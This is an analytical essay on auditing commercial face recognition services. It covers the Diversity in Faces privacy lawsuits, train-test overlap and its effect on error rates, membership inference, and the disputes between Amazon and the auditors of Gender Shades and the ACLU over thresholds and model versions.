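IBM created its Diversity in Faces dataset to help make face recognition fairer. *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington that ended the case against Microsoft, describes the dataset's history. In 2014 Yahoo released about 100 million photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr, the photo-sharing site it then owned. IBM's researchers took one million of them and added measurements and estimates, including skin colour, age, gender and distances between facial features, so that other researchers could assess the diversity of their own datasets. IBM gave the dataset free to researchers who agreed to use it only for non-commercial research.

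The dataset included at least 61 photographs uploaded by Steven Vance and 24 by Tim Janecyk, both of Illinois. Janecyk photographed people on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names. Someone could therefore be in the dataset without ever having used Flickr.

In 2020 the two men sued Microsoft under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to inform people and get written permission before obtaining their biometric data. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* describes parallel suits against IBM, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst, a face recognition company.

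| Defendant | How the case ended | Did it use the dataset in its products? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Dismissed by agreement | Not decided |
| FaceFirst | Dismissed by agreement | Not decided |
| Microsoft | Judgment for Microsoft, October 2022 | No evidence that it did |
| Amazon | Judgment for Amazon, October 2022 | No, according to the court |
| Google | Settled, October 2025 | Not decided |

The Microsoft ruling gives the fullest account of how the dataset reached a vendor. In February 2019, a contractor downloaded it while working out how to evaluate a face recognition product that Microsoft was considering buying. The contractor inspected some of the images and rejected them because they were low quality and did not look like passport photographs. Later that month, an intern downloaded the dataset for a study of how people judge whether faces are similar. The intern gave up after about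 half an hour because the dataset did not have several photographs of the same person.

Judge James Robart ruled for Microsoft without a trial. He found that the Illinois law did not apply, because the relevant conduct had not occurred mainly in Illinois, and that the plaintiffs had no evidence that Microsoft had benefited from their biometric data. Someone at Microsoft could still have trained a model on the images, since the company could not establish where the contractor had stored the dataset and the contractor acknowledged that others could have opened it. But neither the contractor nor the intern knew of any other group using it, and two years of litigation revealed no such use, so the Face API was probably not trained on it.

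Robart ruled for Amazon on the same day. *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*, an account by the law firm Perkins Coie, says that researchers working with both companies had found the dataset unsuitable. Their reasons included its camera angles and lack of demographic balance, although IBM had built the dataset to promote diversity.

IBM's early defence was less successful. According to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*, a judge rejected its argument that the law's exception for photographs also covers the data that software extracts from them. The parties agreed to end the case before a court ruled on whether IBM had broken the law.

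The plaintiffs accused Google of using the dataset to improve its face recognition. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but part of it survived after the plaintiffs amended their complaint, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) dates the settlement notice to 10 October 2025. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the public still does not know whether the accusation was true.

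The lawsuits were about one dataset, so they did not reveal which images the vendors had used to train their services. That matters to auditors because public test sets can come from the same sources. Jaiswal and colleagues, for example, took 2,100 of their test images from FairFace, a collection that also draws on Yahoo's Flickr release.

### Why vendors disclose so little

None of the three companies explains in these documents why it publishes so little about training data. Some of the gaps may be oversights, at least at Microsoft, whose transparency note still has the unfilled placeholder "insert purpose" in its definition of face detection.

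Vendors can reasonably treat their training data as a trade secret. AWS describes finding, cleaning and labelling data as "a time-consuming and expensive task", and a rival that learned which collections worked well could avoid some of that expense. This is a good reason to withhold the images and the names of suppliers, but a weaker reason to withhold summary figures. A rival could not rebuild a dataset from knowing that it covers two million people, 8% of them over 65. The figures might show competitors where a product is weak, but customers have good reason to want that information too.

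Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold the images themselves. IBM shared links to photographs of strangers, with measurements of their faces, and Microsoft later could not say where one of its copies had been. Totals expose no one unless a group is very small. Secrecy can also harm privacy, because people cannot ask a vendor to delete photographs they do not know it has. AWS lets celebrities ask to be removed from celebrity recognition, but its FAQs describe no similar procedure for other people whose pictures it may have obtained elsewhere.

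The court cases also give vendors a legal reason not to disclose their training data. IBM described its dataset openly, and people whose photographs were in it sued IBM and four other companies. The FTC charged IntelliVision over a claim about training data that the company had chosen to advertise. A vendor that publishes nothing reduces both risks. Even winning in court is expensive. Amazon and Microsoft spent more than two years defending themselves over a dataset that, according to the court, neither had used in its business.

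IntelliVision was accused of making a false claim, which a vendor with accurate records can avoid. Naming the source of training images adds little risk if the people in them gave written permission. The risk is greater without that permission, but those people also have a stronger claim to know that their images were used.

In the 2022 ruling, Robart decided where the conduct had taken place and found no evidence that the companies had profited from the data. He did not decide whether a company may train a commercial product on such photographs in Illinois without permission. An unnamed industry executive therefore read too much into the ruling when telling FindBiometrics that it "helps clear up the use of public data in training sets".

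## What can an audit conclude when the training data are unknown?

Suppose an auditor sends a service two photographs each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the service fails to match 3% of the men's pairs and 6% of the women's. The auditor might conclude that the service did worse on the women in this test, that it will do worse on women in general, or that its training data contained too few women. Without knowing the training data, the auditor can draw only the first conclusion.

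The audit can report the 3-point gap it measured. The gap is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and nothing the vendor could reveal about its training data would change the count.

The conclusion about women in general depends partly on the photographs. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms for NIST. On police mugshots, the algorithms failed to match Asian and American Indian people more often than white and African American people. On lower-quality border photographs, they generally failed more often on people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The report attributes the difference to image quality and advises owners to test a system on the images it will process.

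An auditor can choose suitable test images but usually can't tell whether the vendor trained on the people in them. This train-test overlap tends to make a service look better than it is. An auditor can therefore still rely on a bad result, since the service would probably do at least as badly on people outside the training data, but a good result may not hold for those people.

Comparisons between groups can mislead when the training data are unknown. Suppose a service fails to match 2% of people in its training data and 8% of everyone else, whatever their group. If the training data include 70% of group A's test subjects and 20% of group B's, the measured failure rates are 3.8% and 6.8%. The gap is real for these test subjects, but the rate would be 8% in both groups for customers who are not in the training data.

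### How common overlap is

In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) checked whether WebFace42M, a training collection of about 2 million people, included people from IJB-C, a standard test set. WebFace42M's creators had said they removed people who appeared in common test sets, including IJB-C.

The researchers compared up to eight photographs of each test subject with one photograph of each person in the training collection and kept the highest similarity score. They used a recogniser trained on a different collection because one trained on WebFace42M would have given high scores to the people in that collection anyway.

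Among 2 million faces, almost anyone has a lookalike, so the researchers measured how closely strangers could match. They took 4,000 people from WebFace42M, excluded each person's own entry and searched for the closest match among the rest. Only one search in 1,000 scored above 0.52, on a scale where identical images score 1, so they used 0.52 as the cutoff.

The search flagged 510 of 3,567 test subjects, or 14.3%, and 148 of those scored above 0.7, the level at which the collection's creators said they had removed people. An annotator looked at 100 of the flagged matches. The training image showed no usable face in 42 of them, and 40 of the other 58 showed the same person. After adjusting for the sampling method, the researchers estimated that 69.2% of the flags were correct, which implies an overlap of about 9.9% (0.692 × 14.3%).

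The estimate is rough. It would be about 7% if all the unusable images were false alarms and 11% if all were true matches. The search could also have missed people because it used one photograph per person in the training collection. But even at 7%, one in 14 people in the test set would also be in the training collection, which was supposed to exclude them.

### The effect on error rates

Dai and colleagues measured the effect of overlap using a different collection, MS1MV3, which developers normally use for training. Their search flagged 88.6% of its 93,431 people as also present in WebFace42M. They tested the same model, trained on WebFace42M, first on everyone in MS1MV3 and then on the 10,102 who remained after they removed the flagged people and duplicate entries.

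| False match rate | False non-match rate, everyone | False non-match rate, flagged people removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The smaller number of people doesn't explain the increase. When the researchers removed people at random instead, the rate in the last row stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%.

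The remaining people may have been harder to recognise for other reasons, though. The search flags people whose photographs match well, so it could miss someone in the training data whose photographs are blurry, and that person would then raise the error rate of the cleaned test. All three models in the experiment were trained on WebFace images, so the experiment could not measure how difficult these faces are for a model that had seen neither group. The increases may therefore overstate the effect of overlap. They also come from a test with 89% overlap and would probably be much smaller on IJB-C.

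Overlap can also distort comparisons between vendors. With everyone included, a public model trained on a smaller part of the WebFace data had 3.2 times the first model's false non-match rate, at a false match rate of one in a million. After the removal, it had 1.5 times the first model's rate, so more than half of the first model's apparent advantage came from overlap.

### Why the threshold falls

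Training pushes apart the face vectors of different people in the training data. Most pairs of different people score low even without this, so it matters mainly for lookalikes. In the experiment, the median score for pairs of different people was almost the same whether or not they were in the training data. But the score exceeded by only one pair in a million was 0.31 for people in the training data and 0.53 for people outside it.

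Testers use those rare high scores to set the threshold. For a false match rate of one in a million, the threshold was 0.34 with everyone included and 0.53 after the removal. Two photographs of the same person that score 0.45 would count as a match in the original test but as a missed match in the cleaned one.

The lowered threshold explains only part of the rise. At the original threshold, the cleaned test gave a false non-match rate of 4.72%, 3.4 times the original 1.38%. Raising the threshold to its proper level multiplied the rate by another 4.1, to about 13.9 times the original. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the threshold accounts for 6% of the rise at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, 34% at 1 in 100,000 and 53% at 1 in 1,000,000.

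An auditor who keeps a service's default threshold avoids the shift in threshold, but overlap between the training data and the test photographs still biases the results. It lowers the measured false match rate because lookalikes in the training data score too low to be matched, and it lowers the measured false non-match rate because photographs of the same person match too easily.

### Earlier estimates

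Earlier studies found much smaller effects. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, found that 46.93% of the people in LFW, a widely used test set, were also in a training collection called MS1MV2. They trained six recognition methods on a version of the collection with those people and on another without them, keeping the number of entries about equal. Overlap raised accuracy by between 0.04 and 1.01 percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the test. (The published averages mostly repeat the results of one method, but averaging all six gives nearly the same range.)

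Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of overlap than Dai and colleagues did, because they retrained the models. But their comparison changed two things at once, since they had also merged duplicate entries for the same person in the version with overlap. When they left the duplicates in, average accuracy on LFW and two variants of it was about the same with overlap as without.

The choice of measure explains much of the difference between the two studies. LFW has equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, 6,000 in all, and accuracy counts both kinds of error together. A lookalike pair that turns up once in a million comparisons barely affects accuracy on this test, but it helps set the threshold in a system that must keep false matches that rare.

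In *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, Dulhanty and Wong (2020) tested the face recogniser ArcFace on 1,000 people from its training data and 1,000 people who were not in it. For each photograph, ArcFace had to find the same person among more than a million images of other people. It ranked the right person first 79.71% of the time for people in the training data and 75.73% of the time for the others.

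The results by sex are more worrying for a bias audit. The system identified women more often than men among people in the training data (80.9% against 78.5%), but less often among people outside it (74.2% against 77.3%). An audit that used only people from the training data would have reported the gap in the wrong direction. The two groups may also have differed in fame or photograph quality, so presence in the training data may not fully explain the reversal.

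### Overlap in face detection

All these results concern recognition and do not transfer directly to detection. A detector learns to tell faces from background, not one person from another, so the explanation based on lookalikes does not apply. A detector could still do better on photographs it was trained on.

This rests only on a suspicion. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compared three academic detectors with those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on the corrupted photographs described earlier. One academic detector, MogFace, had an average precision of 92.8% on Adience, while the commercial services had between 82.5% and 87.6%. MogFace also beat them on UTKFace, but on MIAP, which contains whole scenes, all three academic detectors did worse than the commercial ones.

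The MogFace paper describes training only on WIDER FACE, but the researchers suspected that the released model might also have been trained on Adience and UTKFace. They also noted that MogFace came out after the commercial services were tested, so it may have been a better detector. Its pattern of results could also arise if MogFace is good at detecting faces in cropped portraits, which make up both Adience and UTKFace. Testing it on newly taken portraits would help, because memorised photographs could not raise its score there.

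### Choosing test images without the training set

Dai and colleagues' search requires a photograph of every person in the training data, which an auditor of a commercial service doesn't have. The auditor could search public collections instead, but a person missing from those may still be in the vendor's private data. Public collections can also become unavailable. The WebFace42M site, for example, no longer offers the data, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the study.

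An auditor who doesn't know the training data can reduce overlap between it and the test images by choosing images that the vendor is unlikely to have. Knott and colleagues used photographs published on the web shortly before their test. Labelling them by hand took 200 hours, at about 12 seconds per image. Their automated method avoids this work by using the services' own scores to decide which photographs show the same person. A full test takes from one day for about 2,000 photographs to four weeks for about 60,000. The method relies on the services being accurate, so it doesn't suit very low-resolution faces.

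Knott and colleagues acknowledge that using new photographs does not ensure that the people in them are new to the service. A vendor may have trained on older pictures of the same celebrities. All five services they tested were more accurate on celebrities than on Olympic athletes. The researchers attribute this to better lighting, poses and resolution, but celebrities are also more likely to be in training data, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

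Photographing volunteers is safer. Dai and colleagues checked five sets of masked faces against WebFace42M, using unmasked photographs of the same people. They flagged 60.0% and 49.3% of the people in the two sets built from lists of Chinese celebrities, but 0%, 0% and 0.3% in the three sets whose creators had photographed people themselves.

The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. A group of n people forms n(n − 1)/2 different-person pairs. A common minimum for a usable estimate is ten expected false matches, which requires 448 people at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, 1,415 at 1 in 100,000 and 4,473 at one in a million. The requirement is higher in practice because pairs that share a person are not independent. In IJB-C, about 6.2 million pairs of people provided as much information as 2.7 million independent ones at the strictest rate.

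Keeping the photographs private protects them for later tests but prevents others from checking the work. Knott and colleagues criticize NIST's secret test sets for this reason. Keeping the photographs private may also conflict with AWS's condition that published benchmarks be repeatable.

Synthetic faces can avoid any overlap with the training data, but their error rates may not apply to real people. Dai and colleagues tested a public model on computer-generated faces and on real people who, according to the team's search, were not in its training data. At a false match rate of one in a million, the model's false non-match rate was 66.12% on the synthetic faces and 18.52% on the real ones. Synthetic faces are better suited to experiments like the simulated-head test than to predicting how often customers will encounter errors.

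Removing overlap doesn't make a test representative either. The researchers had tested the real faces using four randomly chosen photographs of each person. When they instead used the first four listed for each person, the false non-match rate fell from 18.52% to 0.85%, because those photographs were more alike. This 22-fold change was larger than the one from removing overlapping people in the earlier experiment.

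### Did better training data help IBM?

The 2018 experiment with simulated heads found that IBM's detector had the mildest skew against darker skin. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* says this was probably because IBM had improved its detectors after an earlier study of bias, and presents the result as evidence that attention to training data can greatly reduce bias. But it also says that detailed descriptions of the services' training data were not available.

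IBM had changed both its data and its neural network, and either change could have reduced the skew. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, said that a new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different neural network that was much more robust.

Puri was also talking about accuracy on the gender classification benchmark that Joy Buolamwini had used to test IBM and other companies. A service can get better at classifying gender without getting better at detecting faces. The simulation study did not test IBM's older detector, so it can't show that the skew shrank. IBM's detector might already have had the mildest skew before the update.

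Microsoft reports that it expanded and revised its training data, collected more data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved its gender classifier. It also revised the benchmark datasets, so any measured improvement could come partly from an easier test.

To isolate the effect of training data, someone has to train the same model on two datasets and keep everything else the same, much as Wu and colleagues tried to do. Only the vendor can run that experiment on a commercial service. An outsider can run it on an open model. The result may show that unbalanced data can cause a gap of the observed size, but it can't show that they caused the gap in the vendor's product.

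### Detectors with published training procedures

An auditor can also test open detectors on the same images as the commercial ones. Dooley and colleagues did this with three academic detectors whose developers had published their code and training procedures, none of which included measures for fairness. They compared how well each detector worked on corrupted photographs of different gender and age groups in three collections.

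In four of the six comparisons, one of the academic detectors had a smaller gap than every commercial service. In the other two, the best academic detector matched the best commercial one. Every detector did worse on older people, except Google's on MIAP.

The researchers conclude that commercial detectors are always at least as biased as an academic one. Their results support this, but the comparison is with the least biased of three academic detectors, which changed from test to test. YOLO5Face had the smallest age gap on Adience but the largest of the three academic gaps on MIAP, where its odds of success were 3.3 times as high for middle-aged people as for older people. A detector with a small gap can also perform poorly for everyone. TinaFace had the smallest gender gap on Adience but an average precision of only 54.9%.

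Comparing the commercial services with academic detectors still helps an audit judge explanations for the age gap. The academic detectors also did worse on older people, so the gap could arise without any unusual flaw in a vendor's secret data. Older faces in these photographs might be harder to detect under noise, or the academic and commercial training data might both include too few older people. If only one vendor's service had shown the gap, the photographs alone could not explain it, but that service's training data, model design and filters would all remain possible causes.

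### East Asian faces in NIST's tests

NIST's 2019 tests provide the best-known hint that training data affect differences in error rates between groups. On photographs from applications for US immigration benefits, Grother and colleagues found the highest false match rates for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and the lowest for Eastern Europeans. The rates often differed by a factor of 100 between countries. A number of algorithms developed in China showed the reverse pattern, with low false match rates on East Asian faces.

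Developers in China probably had more East Asian faces to train on. This would explain the result well, because an algorithm trained on more of these faces would learn to distinguish more East Asian lookalikes. The pattern also appeared in several algorithms, which makes it stronger evidence than a result from a single product such as IBM's.

NIST did not examine the training data, and the country where an algorithm is developed can affect more than the data used to train it. A company whose customers are mostly Chinese is likely to test on Chinese faces, notice false matches among them and adjust its model to reduce them. NIST's summary of the study states that it did not explore causes and names training data only as a possible connection for further research. Grother called the results an encouraging sign that more diverse data may produce more equitable outcomes.

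An auditor can use this finding to decide what to test. A service from a US company deserves a careful check for false matches between East Asian faces, and a Chinese service may need closer testing on other groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a more recent table of error rates by age, sex and race, last updated in March 2025. However, an auditor cannot infer the share of East Asian faces in a vendor's training data from low error rates on those faces.

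### Inferring training data from outputs

Membership inference is a more direct approach that uses a model's behaviour to test whether a particular person or image was in the training data. Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 recognition models to see how well this works (*Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, 2026).

Training pulls together the face vectors of each person in the data, so photographs of that person should produce vectors more similar to one another than photographs of someone outside the data would. The simplest measure is the average similarity between all pairs of a person's photographs. With ten photographs, that means averaging 45 scores.

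The reported figure is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For models trained on 1,000 people, the best of four measures reached at least 0.99. For models trained on 100,000 people, it reached only 0.64 to 0.73, and combining all four measures raised this to between 0.68 and 0.80. If the trend continues, these measures would separate the two groups even less well for a commercial model trained on millions of people.

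A value of 0.70 is too low to identify individuals reliably. If the scores of people in the training data and people outside it follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of those outside correctly flags only about 6% of those inside. In a test of 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data, it would correctly flag about six and wrongly flag nine.

Öztürk and Marcel also summarise two methods with higher reported accuracy, FACE-AUDITOR and the Membership Inference Test (MINT), which need different kinds of access.

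| Method | Access needed | What it identifies | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Öztürk and Marcel, best single measure | Face vectors, plus two training settings for some measures | People | 0.64–0.73 at 100,000 people, where 0.5 is chance |
| Öztürk and Marcel, four measures combined | Face vectors, both training settings, and examples of people inside and outside the data | People | 0.68–0.80 at 100,000 people |
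| FACE-AUDITOR | Similarity scores | People | Up to 99% accuracy, on four models |
| MINT | The model's internal activity | Single images | Up to 90% accuracy, on three models |

An outside auditor cannot use MINT. Rekognition does not return face vectors, but it does return similarity scores, so an auditor could still try FACE-AUDITOR or the average-similarity measure. FACE-AUDITOR's 99% result may not apply to a commercial service, because its developers tested it on systems that learn each new person from a few photographs, and a vendor's model may work differently.

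The auditor would also need people outside the training data whose photographs resemble those in it. Profile views and poor image quality make a person's photographs less alike, as does absence from the training data. Öztürk and Marcel estimate that a change from frontal photographs to a mix of frontal and profile ones could add 0.26 to the measured value, and a drop in image quality could add 0.22. Training itself added only 0.21 above chance in models trained on 100,000 people. An auditor who compared studio portraits of celebrities with phone pictures of volunteers could therefore find strong signs of membership even if the vendor had trained on neither group.

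## Can a vendor reject a finding because the wrong version or settings were tested?

An audit's result depends on the feature, model version and settings that the auditor tested. A vendor can object to any of these, and Amazon objected to all three in 2018 and 2019. Its objections weakened some of the conclusions people drew from the tests but did not show that the measurements were wrong.

### Gender Shades

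*Gender Shades*, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018, tested how accurately services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classified people as male or female. The test photographs showed members of parliament, 44.6% of them women and 46.4% of them people with darker skin. In May 2017, the gap between the highest and lowest error rates for any group was 20.8 percentage points for Microsoft, 33.7 for Face++ and 34.4 for IBM. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the paper in December 2017, and all three released new versions within 190 days.

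IBM also tested its new version on its own replica of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested IBM's service in August 2018, they measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors accepted whichever label scored higher.

Discarding uncertain answers can greatly lower an error rate. Lowering it from 16.97% to 3.46% on a single set of photographs would require discarding at least 14% of the answers, even if every discarded answer was wrong. A vendor that reports accuracy above a confidence threshold should therefore also report how many faces got no answer.

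### Twenty-eight members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaign group, tested Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, using its default settings. The ACLU loaded 25,000 arrest photographs into the service and searched them for every member of Congress. Rekognition falsely matched 28 of the 535 members to people in the photographs (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

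Nearly 40% of the falsely matched members were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. The error rate was about 10% for non-white members (11 of roughly 107) and 4% for white members (17 of roughly 428). Gizmodo Australia mistakenly reported non-white members' 39% share of the false matches as their error rate.

The default similarity threshold was 80%. On the day the ACLU published its results, an AWS spokesperson wrote that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that AWS guided police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). The next day Matt Wood, who ran AWS's artificial intelligence business, recommended 99% for police work. AWS also reran the test on a larger dataset and reported no misidentifications.

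The ACLU answered with an example from AWS's own blog. In a June 2017 guest post, *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement* (Adzima, 2017), an analyst at the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, described searching mugshots with Rekognition. The post's sample code sets no threshold in the web version, so the service's default would apply, and sets a threshold of 0.85 in the mobile version.

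ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* describes that setting, 0.85, as 85%. But Rekognition's similarity scores run from 0 to 100, so if the threshold uses the same scale, 0.85 means less than 1% and filters out almost nothing. Either way, police who copied the code would have used a much lower threshold than AWS recommended a year later.

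The risk of a false match depends on the size of the database as well as the threshold. Rekognition compared each member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, so a false match rate of about 2 in a million comparisons led to false matches for 5.2% of them. Washington County had loaded 300,000 mugshots. At the same rate, a search of that database would falsely match nearly half of the people who were not in it, or somewhat fewer if many of the mugshots showed the same people.

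Wood also objected that a skewed mugshot database could distort the results. This is possible because a person has more potential lookalikes in a database with more people from the same group. As a rough check, if the service were equally accurate for everyone and only confused people within the same broad group, about 73% of the mugshots would have to show people of colour to produce error rates of 10% and 4%. The ACLU could have answered the objection by publishing the make-up of its database.

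### Amazon's objections to the follow-up

Raji and Buolamwini published their follow-up to *Gender Shades* in January 2019. They used the same photographs and also tested services from Amazon and Kairos, a smaller vendor. The table shows the difference in error rate between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Service | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
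| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Amazon's service made no errors on men with lighter skin and misclassified 31.4% of women with darker skin. Wood replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* the day after publication.

The researchers had tested gender classification, a facial analysis feature, but their paper described its targets as "commercial facial recognition products". Wood's best objection was that Rekognition's facial analysis and face recognition differ in both technology and training data. A 31% error rate in classifying gender therefore doesn't measure how often the service would match an innocent person to a mugshot. But the finding is still valid for gender classification, which AWS was also selling.

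Wood then made a similar unsupported inference in the other direction. He argued against the study by citing a recognition test in which AWS compared parliamentary photographs with a million other images and found no false matches at a 99% threshold. That test has no bearing on gender classification, and Wood did not report how many true matches the service missed at that threshold.

Raji and Buolamwini ran their test on 21 August 2018, and AWS released what Wood called a significant set of improvements in November. The objection that the paper described a version AWS had since replaced was therefore accurate, but customers had been using that version in August. Almost any published audit is open to this objection, since writing and reviewing a paper takes months.

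To show that the new version was better, AWS tested its gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found "no significant difference in accuracy" but published no error rates. A 31-point gap would have been obvious in groups of that size, so the result is reasonable evidence that the new version had no gap that large on those images.

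A later outside test supports AWS on this point. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested services in October 2019 on 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities. Amazon's service classified gender correctly 99.75% of the time, and Microsoft's 99.94%. Celebrities may be easier to classify than parliamentarians, partly because vendors may have trained on pictures of celebrities, so some of the improvement could come from the change of test set.

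The same test found large gaps in estimating age, a task the earlier audits had not covered. Accuracy differed between the best-served and worst-served groups by 29.1 percentage points for Amazon and 29.5 for Microsoft. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may encourage companies to improve only on the tasks the auditors tested. A vendor's announcement of a new version is therefore weak evidence about anything the vendor has not retested.

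The objection about the threshold was the weakest. Wood wrote that AWS did not know which threshold the researchers had used and that results were "much different" at the recommended one. But he recommended a threshold only for face recognition by police (99%), and gave none for gender classification. The researchers had accepted the label the service returned, as a customer who sets no threshold would.

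### The auditors' replies

In an online reply, Buolamwini argued that people often use default settings, some customers still use old versions, and police can use gender classification to narrow a search (Biometric Update, *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*). She asked how many customers had adopted the new version. She also pointed out that a service can return a wrong result with high confidence, and that AWS had not described the demographic make-up of its own test data.

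Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that face recognition is one of a family of tasks that all need oversight. That is a good reason to audit gender classification, but an auditor cannot infer one task's error rate from another's.

Buolamwini also warned in her post that many studies count only the faces a service detects, which hides failures to detect people of colour. The follow-up itself left undetected faces out of its error rates. AWS did not object to this omission. Doing so would have suggested that the service's accuracy was even lower when undetected faces were counted.

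The Washington County sheriff's office, the only police force that Amazon had acknowledged as a Rekognition customer, undercut AWS's defense when it told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold" (*Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined*). The office added that it treated results as leads and that its investigators could not act on a lead alone.

AWS's documents did not clearly forbid police from using a threshold below 99%. Gizmodo quotes a passage that allowed lower thresholds in cases that benefit from more potential matches, such as finding missing persons. An Amazon spokesperson said that police who use a lower threshold are not using the service irresponsibly. *About-Face*, an account by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that Amazon had worked with Washington County on a system that listed the most likely matches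 no matter how low their scores were.

A lower threshold can be sensible if a trained person checks every result, because missing a suspect may then be a bigger problem than having an extra face on the list. One of the sheriff's slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden. But AWS could not consistently dismiss a test at 80 as misuse while helping a customer work without a threshold.

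### When each side is right

The vendor's best argument is that a low threshold makes any recognition system produce false matches, so a test at the wrong threshold reflects the tester's choice more than the model's quality. Wood compared rejecting the service on this basis to throwing away an oven because someone set the temperature wrong and burned a pizza. The argument is strongest when the vendor clearly stated the right setting before the test. AWS's contract requires customers to follow its technical documentation, which further strengthens the argument where that documentation is definite.

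The auditors' best argument is that people are affected by the service as customers actually use it. In an open letter to Amazon, quoted by POGO, AI researchers wrote that testers should examine such systems "in ways that it is likely to be used". The vendor chose the default settings, which apply unless a customer changes them. If the default threshold of 80 is unsafe for police, AWS could have made police choose a threshold before their first search.

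Whether the vendor's objection holds depends on what the auditor claims. In the ACLU's test, Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress at its default threshold, and that is true whatever AWS recommends. Claiming that police searches falsely match 5% of people requires evidence about the thresholds and databases that police use. Claiming that Rekognition cannot tell the members of Congress from the people they were matched with requires a test at the best available settings, which the ACLU did not run.

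The second claim can be put into numbers. If a share q of searches use the default and the others follow the recommendation, the overall rate of false matches is

q × (rate at the default) + (1 − q) × (rate at the recommended setting)

The ACLU found a false-match rate of 5.2% at the default threshold, and AWS reported zero at 99%. With those figures, the overall rate is 1% if a fifth of searches use the default and 4.2% if four fifths do. AWS's objection therefore works only if few searches use the default. AWS is better placed than any auditor to know that share, but Amazon declined to tell Gizmodo whether it tracks the thresholds its customers use.

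An auditor can avoid most of this dispute by setting the threshold to zero and saving every score. The auditor can then use the same searches to calculate results at thresholds of 80, 95 and 99, and report missed matches alongside false ones. The vendor can no longer object that the auditor tested the wrong threshold, though it can still argue about which one matters.

AWS has since made its advice clearer. In its face recognition FAQ, AWS leaves the choice of threshold to the customer, but recommends 99% where accurate matches are important and describes 80% as acceptable for a personal photo collection. The default is still 80%, so a police force that never changes it is using the threshold AWS describes as acceptable for personal photos.

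### Faces below a stated minimum

The same reasoning applies to an audit that includes very small faces, but customers have less control over face size than over a threshold, which they can change in a line of code.

Suppose an auditor sends Microsoft's service full-HD images containing 1,000 faces, 300 of them smaller than the stated minimum of 36 pixels. The service detects 60 of the small faces and 644 of the other 700, which is 70.4% of all the faces but 92% of those at or above the minimum. Microsoft could fairly reject a claim that its detector misses about 30% of the faces it is designed to find. But if the test faces matched those a door camera records, Microsoft could not reject a claim that the camera would miss about 30% of visitors when using the service.

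A vendor's objection is stronger when the test ignored a documented limit than when it ignored a recommendation. Microsoft tells customers that faces under 36 pixels won't be detected, so a customer who relies on detecting them has ignored a warning. AWS only recommends that faces fill at least 5% of the image's shorter side, so a customer who sends smaller ones is still using the service in a way AWS allows.

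The relevant minimum is the one the vendor had published on the day of the test. If the vendor later raises it because of a bad result, the new figure may be good advice for customers, but it does not put the earlier test outside the specification. Reporting recall separately above and below the minimum lets readers judge both claims.

### Which model answered?

Microsoft's customers can specify which of its three detection models to use in each request, so an auditor can record exactly which one the test used. Since Microsoft recommends detection_03 over the default, detection_01, it could object to a test of the default much as Amazon did. Testing both models would answer the objection. The choice also affects which outputs are available, because detection_02, unlike the other two, does not support Microsoft's rating of whether a face is good enough for recognition.

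AWS's published response format for its face detection command includes bounding boxes, attributes and confidence scores, but no model version. Google's published example of a face detection response also has no model name. If either company replaced its detector during an audit, the auditor would have to detect the change from the results.

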